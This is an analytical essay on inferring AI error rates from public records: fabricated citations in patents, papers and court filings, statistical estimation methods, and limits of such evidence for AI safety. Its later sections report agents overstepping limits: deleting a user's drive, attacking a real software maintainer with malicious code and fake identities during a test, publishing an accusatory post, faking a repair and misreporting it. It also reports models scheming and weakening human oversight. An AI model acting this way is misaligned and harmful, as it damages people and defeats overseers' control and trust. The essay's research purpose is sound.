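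The rates per 1,000 words and per drawing are calculated from the published averages. The human patents had more low-risk defects, mostly typing and formatting mistakes. The AI texts had nearly six times as many high-risk defects, which include fabricated technical details and missing details that the claims require. Many of these defects were contradictions between sections, or between the description and the claims.

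The 89% for MindFlowing results partly from how the test was done. The tool generated its text without figures, and its list of drawings contained unusable codes, so the researchers completed the list by hand from the rest of the text. The gap is much smaller without the drawing mismatches, with averages of 7.0 defects per human patent, 7.8 for Eureka and 8.7 for MindFlowing.

The study estimates something close to $f$, the model failure rate in the equation for recorded errors, for two tools and one kind of request. None of its figures is a rate for real filings. The human patents were finished documents that their drafters had been able to correct, while nearly all the AI texts were raw output. An attorney who used Eureka would presumably fix some of the defects before filing. However, the tools received the claims and technical details of a completed patent, and an inventor who gives a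 chatbot one paragraph leaves it far more to make up. The study also fixed the AI-assisted share at one half, so it provides no estimate of how many real applicants use such tools.

The results may also be out of date. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports claims by current and former lawyers at Google and Meta that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests. Both companies sell or promote AI, and attorneys' preferences don't show how many defects the drafts contain. Still, the claims are a reason not to apply the 2025 figures to current tools.

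### Patents were already getting longer

Patent descriptions were growing long before ChatGPT, so someone comparing patents from before and after its release could mistake this older trend for an effect of AI. *The Expanding Patent Document* (Crouch, 2026) reports that the average description grew from about 3,500 words in the early 1980s to over 13,000 by 2025. Across 7.6 million applications published from 2005 to early 2025, length increased smoothly. Crouch attributes the growth mainly to fees. Applicants pay extra for each claim beyond twenty, but the fee for a long document does not affect the vast majority of applications, so descriptions can grow at almost no cost.

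Growth from 3,500 to 13,000 words over four decades is about 3% a year. At that rate, descriptions from 2025 would be about 1,500 words longer than those from 2021 even if nobody had used AI. Each would contain about 13% more defects if the number of defects per word stayed the same.

However, the smooth trend doesn't rule out an effect of AI on length. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after its first filing date, so most of the newest documents in Crouch's data were first filed no later than about autumn 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Crouch leaves open whether AI will speed up the growth.

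### Why nobody has counted

The same delay hides recent AI use from everyone outside the patent offices. In December 2026, most applications first filed after June 2025 are still secret. Examiners are also slow to reach them. *PatRe* (2026), which introduces a test of AI on patent examination, reports that the USPTO received 475,223 applications in 2025, had 837,928 waiting, and took 20.5 months on average to send its first response.

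Steptoe's *AI Can Draft Your Patent. It Can’t Sign It* explains that the USPTO's 2024 guidance permits AI drafting and imposes no general duty to disclose it, but requires a person to sign nearly all correspondence. The signature identifies who is responsible for the text, but not which tool produced it. Applicants must also tell the office about information that bears on whether the invention deserves a patent. Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, notes that a conversation with an AI can trigger this duty if the applicant learns such information from it, but that using AI does not trigger it by itself.

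Drafts and prompts normally stay confidential between client and attorney, and detectors struggle with formulaic legal prose. *A statistical approach of distinguishing patent abstracts* (2026) compares 500 abstracts of Taiwanese applications from 2020 with abstracts that ChatGPT generated under controlled conditions. Like the Patsnap comparison, it studies AI text made for research, not real AI-assisted filings. The known fabrications in patent disputes come from court documents. For example, the USPTO's first discipline order over AI-invented citations concerned a chart that an attorney had submitted in a lawsuit (Nikolaidis, 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites*).

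The strongest hint of widespread AI drafting comes from Australia. Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025) counts provisional applications, which are cheap first filings that reserve a filing date. People without a patent attorney filed 2,563 of them in the first ten months of 2025, compared with an average of 934 in the same months of the previous five years. Attorneys' filings fell by only 3.2%. Mark Summerfield, who writes Patentology, can think of no plausible explanation except generative AI. His inference is reasonable, given the sudden jump after years of stability, but it is based on the number of filings, not their text.

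Most of these documents will probably never become public. In 2017, Summerfield found that over 90% of self-filed provisional applications led to no further action. If that still holds, at most about 250 of the 2,563 will lead to a full application that the office might publish. Summerfield also looked for published full applications from the previous year that seemed AI-drafted and found none, but most of the self-filed ones were not yet due to be published.

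Total patent filings show no surge. Davis reports in *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth* (2026) that American applications fell by 9% in 2025. The European patent attorney Hélio Roque finds no significant increase in European applications between 2020 and 2025. AI use could still be common, because an attorney who drafts with AI may file the same number of applications as before.

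### A study that could be done now

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what share of patent applications are written with AI assistance, or of how many contain fabricated citations. Both estimates are feasible, because the full texts of published American applications are free to download. They now include most applications first filed up to mid-2025, so they cover mid-2024, when the steepest rise in fabricated citations in scientific papers began.

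Researchers could estimate the AI-assisted share of applications by counting words that became more common than expected, as Holzwarth and colleagues did for biomedical papers. They would need a new word list, because the 379 marker words in that study come from another kind of writing. They would also have to correct for length. Suppose a word appears in 30% of descriptions, at random places in the text. If descriptions become 13% longer, the word will appear in about 33% of them, and the lower-bound formula will give an AI-assisted share of at least 4.5% when the true share is zero. Comparing passages of a fixed length would avoid this error.

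A new patent application may be a "continuation", which repeats the description of an earlier application under new claims, so its text may be many years old. Researchers should exclude continuations and sort the rest by first filing date. They should also analyse translations separately, because a model may have translated a description that a person wrote.

To look for fabricated citations, researchers could sample applications first filed in 2019 to 2021 and in early 2025, extract the scientific papers cited in the descriptions, look them up in the indexes, and search by hand for any that are missing. The lists printed on the front of granted patents are less suitable because examiners add sources of their own. The study would need about 3,700 applications from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like the one in *GhostCite*, from 0.89% to 1.61% of documents.

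The same sample could show whether mismatched drawings have become more common. Chai and colleagues' software caught 95.6% of the mismatches in their test, but it also flagged 13% of the correct drawings. In human-written patents, where only about 4% of drawings are wrong, roughly four in five of its flags would be false. It could still measure a change between the two periods if its false-positive rate stayed the same. Researchers would have to check that by hand, because longer descriptions with more reference numbers are harder for the software to match.

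## Can a model's own failure rate be recovered from the record?

Audits count errors in finished documents. Someone deciding how far to trust an AI model needs a different number, the model failure rate. In principle, one could calculate it by working backwards through the chain of factors between a model's output and a recorded error. But the calculation has no unique solution, even under ideal conditions. Suppose an auditor has found every fabricated reference in a set of papers and correctly subtracted the human baseline. The remaining artifact rate per reference is

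$$r = p \times f \times s,$$

where $p$ is the share of references that models supplied, $f$ is the model failure rate (here, the share of those references that are fabricated), and $s$ is survival. The following numbers are invented:

| | Papers A | Papers B |
|---|---|---|
| References that models supplied | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that are fabricated | 5% | 1% |
| Fabrications that survive checking | 30% | 50% |
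| Artifact rate | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The models behind papers A fabricate five times as often as those behind papers B, but nobody could tell this from the papers. Checking more papers would make the 0.3% figure more precise, but unless we know $p$ and $s$, any failure rate from 0.3% to 100% is consistent with it.

Real figures leave the failure rate almost as uncertain. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of the references in arXiv papers from August 2025 were invented, above the old baseline. If models supplied between 5% and 50% of all references, and between 10% and 90% of their fabrications remained in the papers, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 78%.

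### What controlled tests measure

A laboratory test avoids this problem because the researchers see every citation a model produces, including those that an author would have deleted. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They looked up the resulting case citations, more than 8,000, in CourtListener and the commercial database Westlaw. The share of nonexistent or misnamed cases was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024. For GPT-5.1, from late 2025, it was 6.57%, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

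If each model answered each prompt once, the average document contained about 11 citations. Assuming errors are independent, a fabrication rate of 1.23% per citation would put at least one fabricated citation in about 13% of documents of that length. A rate of 6.57% would put at least one in about 53%.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, collected filings with AI-generated hallucinations and reconstructed prompts that could have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff should have to pay court fees, and tells the model to cite relevant cases. Using real failures makes the test realistic, but it also selects requests on which some model has already failed, so the failure rates may be too high for legal drafting in general. Their conclusion also covers only free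 and low-cost models, and many lawyers presumably pay for better ones.

Other tests give very different figures. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study of questions about federal court cases, in which hallucination rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT running GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The type of request probably explains much of the difference from the drafting test. A question about a particular case requires the model to discuss that case, however obscure, while a model drafting a brief can choose which cases to cite. GPT-3.5 mostly chose landmark decisions, with a median of over 500 later citations.

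*GhostCite* benchmarked 13 models by asking each for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.2% for a DeepSeek model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Xu and colleagues call these rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate of real-world prevalence, because authors normally look for a reference to support a particular argument rather than asking for a long list.

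OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 50.9% in that benchmark. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models and found a rate of only 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. The smaller model is unlikely to be that much more reliable. One possible reason for the gap is that *GhostCite* required a fixed number of references, whereas the number varied in Naser's test, and GPT-5-mini gave only about half as many as most other models. A model that can stop early may leave out its most doubtful references.

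### Prompts, search and definitions

Small changes in a request can greatly change the failure rate. When Naser asked for "recent and influential" work, 74.1% of the references were fabricated, compared with 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" work. All ten models did worse on recent work. The rate for the whole test, which also included other prompts, was about 42%. *GhostCite* shows the same pattern, with 27.6% of the references that models dated to 2000 invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated to 2025. This is probably because recent papers appear rarely or not at all in the training text. An author writing about a new subject therefore faces a much higher failure rate than one using the same model to write about an old subject.

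The prompt also determines whether a response contains citations that could be wrong. When Naser put the same questions to the models without asking for sources, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation.

Tay found that academic search products almost never invented a reference, but in *GhostCite*, turning on online search had no consistent effect. Xu and colleagues reached the models through an outside platform and warn that its search setting may not have activated the developers' full tools. Users may not know what their tools do either. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose firm admitted that nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings. She had wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked its own citations.

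The definition of failure matters as much as the request. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, had GPT-5.5 suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, without any search tool. They did this once at low and once at high "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much computation the model uses before it answers. Topaz and colleagues included GPT-5.5 in their test of 26 models, which asked for one missing reference at a time. Together, the two tests give at least six failure rates for one model:

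| Request to GPT-5.5 | What counts as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 references, high effort | Not even a loose match in the databases | 6.8% |
| 20 references, low effort | Not even a loose match in the databases | 12.4% |
| 20 references, high effort | No close match for title and authors | 15.2% |
| 20 references, low effort | No close match for title and authors | 21.7% |
| One missing reference | No real paper with a correct identifier | 24.2% |
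| One missing reference | Any wrong detail, such as an invented co-author | 51.9% |

An audit of published papers that searches only for titles uses roughly the definition in the first two rows, so it would miss most of the errors included in the last row but not in the first two.

None of these citation tests includes a model released after May 2026, and evidence about newer models comes mainly from factual questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports November results from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model that was still unreleased, had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. In the benchmark's original version, the hallucination rate was the share of questions answered wrongly out of all those not answered correctly, so a model could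 lower it by declining to answer instead of guessing. If that definition still applies, at most 2.3% of the model's responses were wrong answers. This is strong evidence that a model can learn not to guess, but it doesn't show how often the model would invent a court case when a user insists on one.

### Which model was it?

Even a perfect estimate of $f$ from public documents would average over all the models people had used, because the documents seldom name the model. Pfefferkorn could identify the tool in fewer than a third of her court cases. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a report in *The Guardian* about a British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case, which reportedly came from an AI response during an internet search. Someone who sees an AI answer this way may never learn which model wrote it. In code, a signature usually names the tool, but many tools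 let the user choose among several models.

Giving the same passage to many models and checking which one invents the same reference seems unlikely to identify the model behind a fabrication. Topaz and colleagues in effect tried this with fifty of their test passages, which came from published papers where the missing reference was a known fabrication. The models rarely reproduced it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the titles they generated had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the published ones, and the identifiers almost never matched. Invented references also vary between runs of the same model. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, valid references recurred far more often than invalid ones.

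The publication date doesn't identify the model either. ChatGPT's default free model went through eight generations in the roughly two years that Liu and colleagues studied, or one every three to four months. Journals take months to publish a paper, and authors may have collected the references long before they submitted it. Papers published in the same month will therefore contain references from several generations. If half the references came from a model that fabricates 1.23% of its citations and half from one that fabricates 6.57%, the combined rate would be 3.9%, which is neither model's rate. A sudden change in the failure rate would also look gradual in the published record.

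With less delay, a model's release could serve as a natural experiment. If a company replaced its default model overnight, people's habits would hardly change in the first week, so a jump in the artifact rate would probably come from the new model. This might work for signed commits, which record the date and often the tool, but the dates for papers and patents are too imprecise.

### More errors from better models

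Changes over time are as ambiguous as levels. In this example, again with invented numbers, the failure rate falls by four fifths and the number of errors still rises eightfold:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted documents | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Model citations per document | 5 | 10 |
| Share of citations fabricated | 10% | 2% |
| Fabrications that survive checking | 20% | 40% |
| Fabricated citations in the record | 100 | 800 |

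The first two changes have clearly happened in the courts. Signs of AI are far more common in federal complaints than in 2023, and Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document.

People have less reason to check the output of better models, but whether they do check less is harder to establish. If a lawyer tests a new tool by looking up ten of its citations and 25% of its citations are fabricated, the lawyer will find at least one fabrication about 94% of the time and will presumably keep checking. At a rate of 1.23%, the lawyer will find none about 88% of the time and may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Checks also take longer than they used to, because GPT-3.5 cited mostly famous cases, whereas the median case cited by one GPT-4o model had only 105 later citations. But news reports about sanctions have given lawyers a strong reason to check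 more, so survival could have moved in either direction.

In one article, Voss reports both the new low on AA-Omniscience and the growth of a public tracker of court cases with AI-fabricated citations, from roughly 200 cases to 1,598 in the year to June 2026. The two findings are compatible. In biomedicine, the *Lancet* audit found that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. If models came to fabricate half as often over those years, the combined effect of the other factors must have risen about twentyfold.

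The same reasoning applies when errors decline. Charlotin's counts for 2026 would also have fallen if the models had stayed the same and half the careless lawyers had started looking up their citations.

### Bounds, surveys and audits

An analyst who can't calculate $f$ can still set limits on it. Since $p$ and $s$ can't exceed 100%, $f$ must be at least as high as the artifact rate, which is 0.39% for the arXiv references. Outside information can raise this lower limit. If a survey established that models supply at most a quarter of references, $f$ would have to be at least 1.6%. An upper limit has to come from laboratory tests, and its accuracy depends on how closely the test prompts match real requests.

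The equation is more useful for estimating $p \times s$ from a known failure rate than for estimating the failure rate itself. The models in Naser's test had failure rates between 11.4% and 56.8%. If the models behind the arXiv papers had rates in that range, then $p \times s$ was between 0.7% and 3.4%. That means roughly one to three references in a hundred came from a model and would have reached the archive even if they had been invented. When a decent laboratory estimate of the failure rate is available, the record is better evidence about how people use models than about the models themselves.

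Surveys of checking habits could narrow the range for $s$. In the *GhostCite* survey, 86.7% of respondents reported that they verify references, although 41.5% admitted copying them unchecked. Xu and colleagues suspect that some respondents exaggerated their diligence. If survival is 41.5%, and models supply 20% of references as in papers A, an artifact rate of 0.3% implies a failure rate of 3.6%. If survival is 13.3%, the share who did not report verifying, the same artifact rate implies 11%. Neither 41.5% nor 13.3% measures survival, because most respondents copied their references from Google Scholar, and the people who take the most references from chatbots may also check the least. A better survey would pick a few references at random from a paper each respondent had just submitted, and ask where each reference came from and whether the respondent had opened it.

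A random audit could go further by asking authors for their drafts and chat logs. If 20 of 2,000 references supplied by models were fabricated, the failure rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 1.5%. Comparing the drafts with the final papers would show how many of the 20 remained in the final papers. The main difficulty would be refusals, because authors who suspect that their references are bad have good reason to withhold their logs.

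Audits can also correct an incomplete list for detection errors, in much the same way as one corrects the share of documents an AI detector flags. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) describes this kind of correction for official registries of rooftop solar panels. Applied to citations, it would remove the effect of imperfect detection, but the result would still be $p \times f \times s$.

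### Estimating a total from two lists

Ecologists and epidemiologists often need to estimate how many cases nobody has seen. In capture-recapture, they compare two incomplete lists of the same population. If the lists are independent, the second should contain the same share of the first list's cases as of all cases. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases on the two lists and $m$ on both, this means $m/n_1 = n_2/N$, so the estimated total is

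$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one register lists 400 court filings from one year that contain fabricated citations, another lists 300, and 60 appear on both. The estimated total is $400 \times 300 / 60 = 2{,}000$. The registers together contain 640 different filings, so about 1,360 are on neither. With an overlap of only 60, the 95% interval for the total is about 1,600 to 2,400.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out four assumptions behind the simple method and applies a more elaborate version to deaths in the Gaza conflict. The simple method assumes that the population does not change between the two counts and that every case has the same nonzero chance of being on a list. It also assumes that the lists are independent and that their entries are matched without error. Registers of AI errors in court violate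 at least two of these assumptions.

The registers are not independent, because compilers copy from one another. Suppose that the second register in the example copies 180 entries from the first. It now has 480 entries, 240 of them on both lists, and the formula gives $400 \times 480 / 240 = 800$. The estimate has fallen from 2,000 to 800, although courts received the same filings. If the second register copied every entry it lacked, the estimate would be 640, as if there were no hidden cases. Liu and colleagues merged Charlotin's data into their own collection of more than 1,000 filings, so one would have to separate what each group had found by itself before applying the formula.

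Removing the copied entries would not make the lists independent. Two compilers who search the same legal databases for the same phrases will tend to find the same cases, and a case that makes the news will reach both of them. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Missed matches make the estimate too high. If ten of the 60 shared filings in the example appeared under different names and nobody noticed, the estimate would rise from 2,000 to 2,400. Two registers with different specialities, such as federal and state courts, would also produce too high an estimate, because their overlap would be small for reasons unrelated to the number of hidden cases.

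A more basic problem is that many filings can't appear on either list. If both lists consist of court decisions that discuss fabricated citations, they exclude any fabrication that no judge mentioned. Capture-recapture would then estimate the total number of such decisions, including those the compilers missed, but not the number of unnoticed fabrications.

Replacing one register with a random audit would be better. A filing's chance of being sampled doesn't depend on whether the register lists it, so the two lists are independent by design, and the audit can find fabrications that no one had noticed. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) cites earlier work on combining the method with representative samples in this way. The audit alone would give an estimate of the total, and the register would make it somewhat more precise.

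### Failures that leave no trace

All of these methods start from errors that reached a document. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) looks at an earlier stage, the conversation between a user and a chatbot. Potts and Sudhof sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 1, 2024. The users received free access in exchange for letting their conversations be published without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether each sampled conversation contained a failure and whether the user gave any sign of a problem.

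Claude found a failure in 62,557 of the conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the failure was visible, and the remaining 9% were mixed. A company that counted only the clearly visible failures would have recorded a failure rate of 7.6%, compared with the estimated rate of 63%.

Part of this silence arises because users sent only one message in 63% of the conversations, so they had no later turn in which to complain. Among longer conversations, 50% of the failures were invisible. "Failure" is also much broader here than in the citation tests. It includes answers that addressed a slightly different goal from the one the user had in mind, as well as confident falsehoods that the user accepted. The judge was also a language model. A second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with it in 94% of cases on a sample of 10,000, but both could be wrong where they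 agree. The 79% is therefore rough, though even the 50% for longer conversations would mean that complaints miss a large share of failures.

Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original responses to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this finding is weaker because no real user saw the new answers. A model had to judge whether a failure would have shown in a conversation that ended after one reply.

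User complaints and public records capture largely different failures. If a user notices that a model has invented a case and objects, the case will probably never reach a court, but if the user accepts it without comment, it may end up in a filing, where a judge can find it. Most conversations never lead to a public document, and bad advice about a medicine or a lease leaves nothing for an auditor to look up.

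Datasets like WildChat avoid the inversion problem, however, because they contain people's actual requests and the answers before anyone corrected them. Researchers could extract every court case and scientific paper that ChatGPT cited in WildChat, look each one up, and calculate $f$ directly for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ordinary use. The result would be at least two and a half years out of date. Potts and Sudhof mention a newer collection, ShareChat, but it ends in October 2025, before any of the models in the GPT-5.5 table above or on Voss's list were released.

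## What can these studies say about AI safety?

An error in a public record may mean that a model wasn't good enough for its task, that a person used it carelessly, or that the model acted against the wishes of its developer or user. AI safety research is most concerned with the third case, which is a failure of alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given" (AISI, 2026).

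A single event can fit all three readings. A user asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. If the tool confused one folder with another, this was an error of competence. The user may also have been careless to let it delete files without asking first. It was misconduct only if the model had information that the drive was off limits and deleted the files anyway. An investigator can establish that only with the instructions and a record of how the model used them, and a finished document rarely contains either.

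A fabricated citation in a court filing is good evidence of the model's incompetence, which the way developers train models explains, and of carelessness by the people who filed it without looking it up. But it is almost no evidence about the model's aims. Suppose that a model with harmful aims and a model without them would each invent 5% of their citations. Finding an invented citation would then not change the odds that the model has harmful aims. ChatGPT also assured Schwartz that *Varghese* was real. A person who said this knowing it was false would be lying, but it is what one would expect from a system that generates plausible text.

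Naboulsi's finding that post-trained models fabricate more when asked for citations comes closest to evidence of misalignment, because training may have taught the models something their developers did not want. But the increase could also come from the models simply following the instruction to cite.

### What the errors reveal about human checking

The records are more informative about the people who check AI output. Many plans for using AI safely depend on a person approving a model's output before it takes effect. Courts and journals are favourable settings for such checks, because the people responsible are professionals and looking up a citation takes a minute or two. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that most nonexistent references in preprints remained in the journal version. People who skip such an easy check will probably also skip harder ones, such as reading a long change to a program.

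Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, expect oversight to weaken further as agents prove useful. They describe operators who review outputs less critically, lose track of what an agent has done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. The counts of agents' pull requests with no recorded human review fit this description, but they don't show that reviews used to be more common.

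This argument is limited because arXiv's moderators and most peer reviewers were not trying to verify references. The invented references that got through show that a check was missing, not that one failed. Someone assigned to watch a dangerous system would presumably look more carefully.

Court records could also show whether warnings and penalties change behaviour, but the published counts aren't enough to tell, because lawyers' use of AI and the models changed over the same period. Pfefferkorn found one lawyer in four cases within 30 days, but that lawyer may have filed all four documents before any judge objected. A fair test would be to audit filings from one court before and after its first well-publicised sanction, and compare the change with that in similar courts.

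Errors can also spread if enough authors copy an invented reference from Google Scholar, because it will then appear many times in the text that developers use to train the next models. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays implies that a model could learn a widely copied fabrication more easily than the details of an obscure real paper. There is little sign of this yet, since the models that Topaz and colleagues tested rarely reproduced known fabrications. However, some of those models may have finished training before the papers containing them appeared.

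### Why common errors may be a poor guide to rare ones

Researchers can count false citations because they are common and a search usually exposes them. The failures that safety researchers fear most are rare and severe, and the model might try to hide them. An audit of public records relies on errors being visible, so it won't find failures that a model has hidden.

There is little evidence on whether the models that invent the most sources also misbehave the most, and what exists doesn't support using citation errors as a proxy for misbehaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in none. In the citation test by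 Topaz's group, however, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26 models, including GPT-5.5.

The comparison shows that a model can rank well on one measure and badly on the other, but two models are too few to establish a pattern. The zero for GPT-5.5 is also less reassuring than it looks, because when the model didn't go through with an attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task.

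### Searching users' posts for misconduct

Some researchers have looked for misconduct directly. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, searched for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. For *Scheming in the wild*, they studied conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. They collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a chat.

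| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Kept by a cheap language model told to include borderline cases | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more out of 9 by Claude Opus 4.6 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 requires clear evidence, such as a screenshot, of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and for which a mundane explanation is less plausible. An incident can still score 5 if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

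The incident that scored 8 began when an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. After a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly ask for such a post. This is unusually good evidence because much of the exchange was public and both people involved described it, but outsiders have to trust that the owner released all the instructions.

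To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. These are respectable results, but the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour. Real examples were far rarer in the full set, where only 895 of 183,420 posts (0.5%) scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave such a score to just one irrelevant post in 400, about half of the 895 would be false alarms. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that small, but rating a random sample of the 895 by hand would show roughly how many are false alarms.

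The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. False alarms at a constant rate would also have risen 1.7-fold, so they can't explain the increase by themselves. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the increase could come from more people using agents or from users posting better evidence. They have no count of how often people used agents during those months, so the increase doesn't show that a given agent became more likely to misbehave.

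Several of the incident reports also rely on the AI's own confession. One agent that had faked a repair reportedly said it did so "so you'd stop being angry". A chatbot tends to agree with a user who accuses it, so such an admission is weak evidence of why it acted. The action itself, such as continuing to delete emails after several commands to stop, is much better evidence.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) had already argued that research on AI scheming was not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. It compares the field with attempts to teach language to apes, which failed because of biased researchers, lax methods and no agreement on what would count as evidence. The CLTR study partly answers this criticism by using a written scoring guide. But it also counts behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert, so not all of its 698 incidents are cases of scheming. The study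 is best read as showing that agents sometimes disregard explicit limits in ordinary use. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, with exceptions such as the deleted drive.

The method can miss failures that users don't notice or don't object to. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no case of a model deliberately underperforming on a test, but an ordinary user has no way to notice one. Users also have to object to a failure before they post about it, and in Potts and Sudhof's sample of ChatGPT conversations, they didn't object to most failures.

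### Other public traces

Bollinger and colleagues considered a wider range of evidence in June 2026. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and human rights investigation about how outsiders might detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They list 12 kinds of observable trace and rate each for feasibility and value. Posted conversations get the highest rating on both, while round-the-clock activity at an inhuman pace gets a low rating for value because it is easy to imitate.

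None of these ratings has been tested. Bollinger and colleagues write that they could not validate their framework against real incidents because nobody has confirmed one. They rate posted conversations highly, but this is not independent support for the CLTR study because Shaffer Shane advised them.

They call open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information) "complementary, not primary" because it can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The trace they consider most reliable is network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. This traffic is visible to the companies that carry it, but mostly not to the people who currently monitor AI for safety risks.

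Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, depend heavily on news reports. They therefore share the weaknesses of Charlotin's register and also over-represent incidents that make good stories. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that journalists are unlikely to cover a technical incident in which nobody died, and that an entry can take weeks or months to appear. Incidents may therefore have occurred even in a year with no entries.

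### The public trace of a test that went wrong

An incident in July 2026 shows that even serious misconduct can leave a public trace that reveals little about it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

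An outsider looking at the project's page could have seen a suspicious change, some accounts that supported it, and a refusal, and inferred that someone was trying to plant harmful code. But a human attacker with several accounts would have left much the same trace. Nothing in it would have identified the model or shown that the accounts belonged to a government test. An agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, which was a possible clue, but a reader could as easily have taken these for messages between human contestants.

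AISI's security staff discovered the incident when they noticed unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and then read the agent's logs. They did not discover it from the public trace. AISI and GitHub later removed what the agent had left behind, which was sensible but means that someone who audits the site today will find even less.

Only the logs and further experiments could show which of the three readings was right, and each proved partly right. The testers had been careless. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the common failure in this and similar incidents was that nobody was monitoring the agents. AISI had also misconfigured some of the tasks, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that there was no permitted solution. Mythos 5 also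 wrongly described the people it was targeting as simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that this was an honest mistake. They replayed the incident in a simulation and added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run, although it usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. It continued in three of 25 runs even when the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest errors should sometimes favour the opposite conclusion.

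Invented court cases are one-sided too, since they presumably tend to favour whoever asked for them. There, however, the request explains the direction.

A model's motives are easy to misread even with full logs. In July, Anthropic described three incidents from its own testing as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, the company concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. An outsider who has only a rejected code change cannot determine the model's motives.

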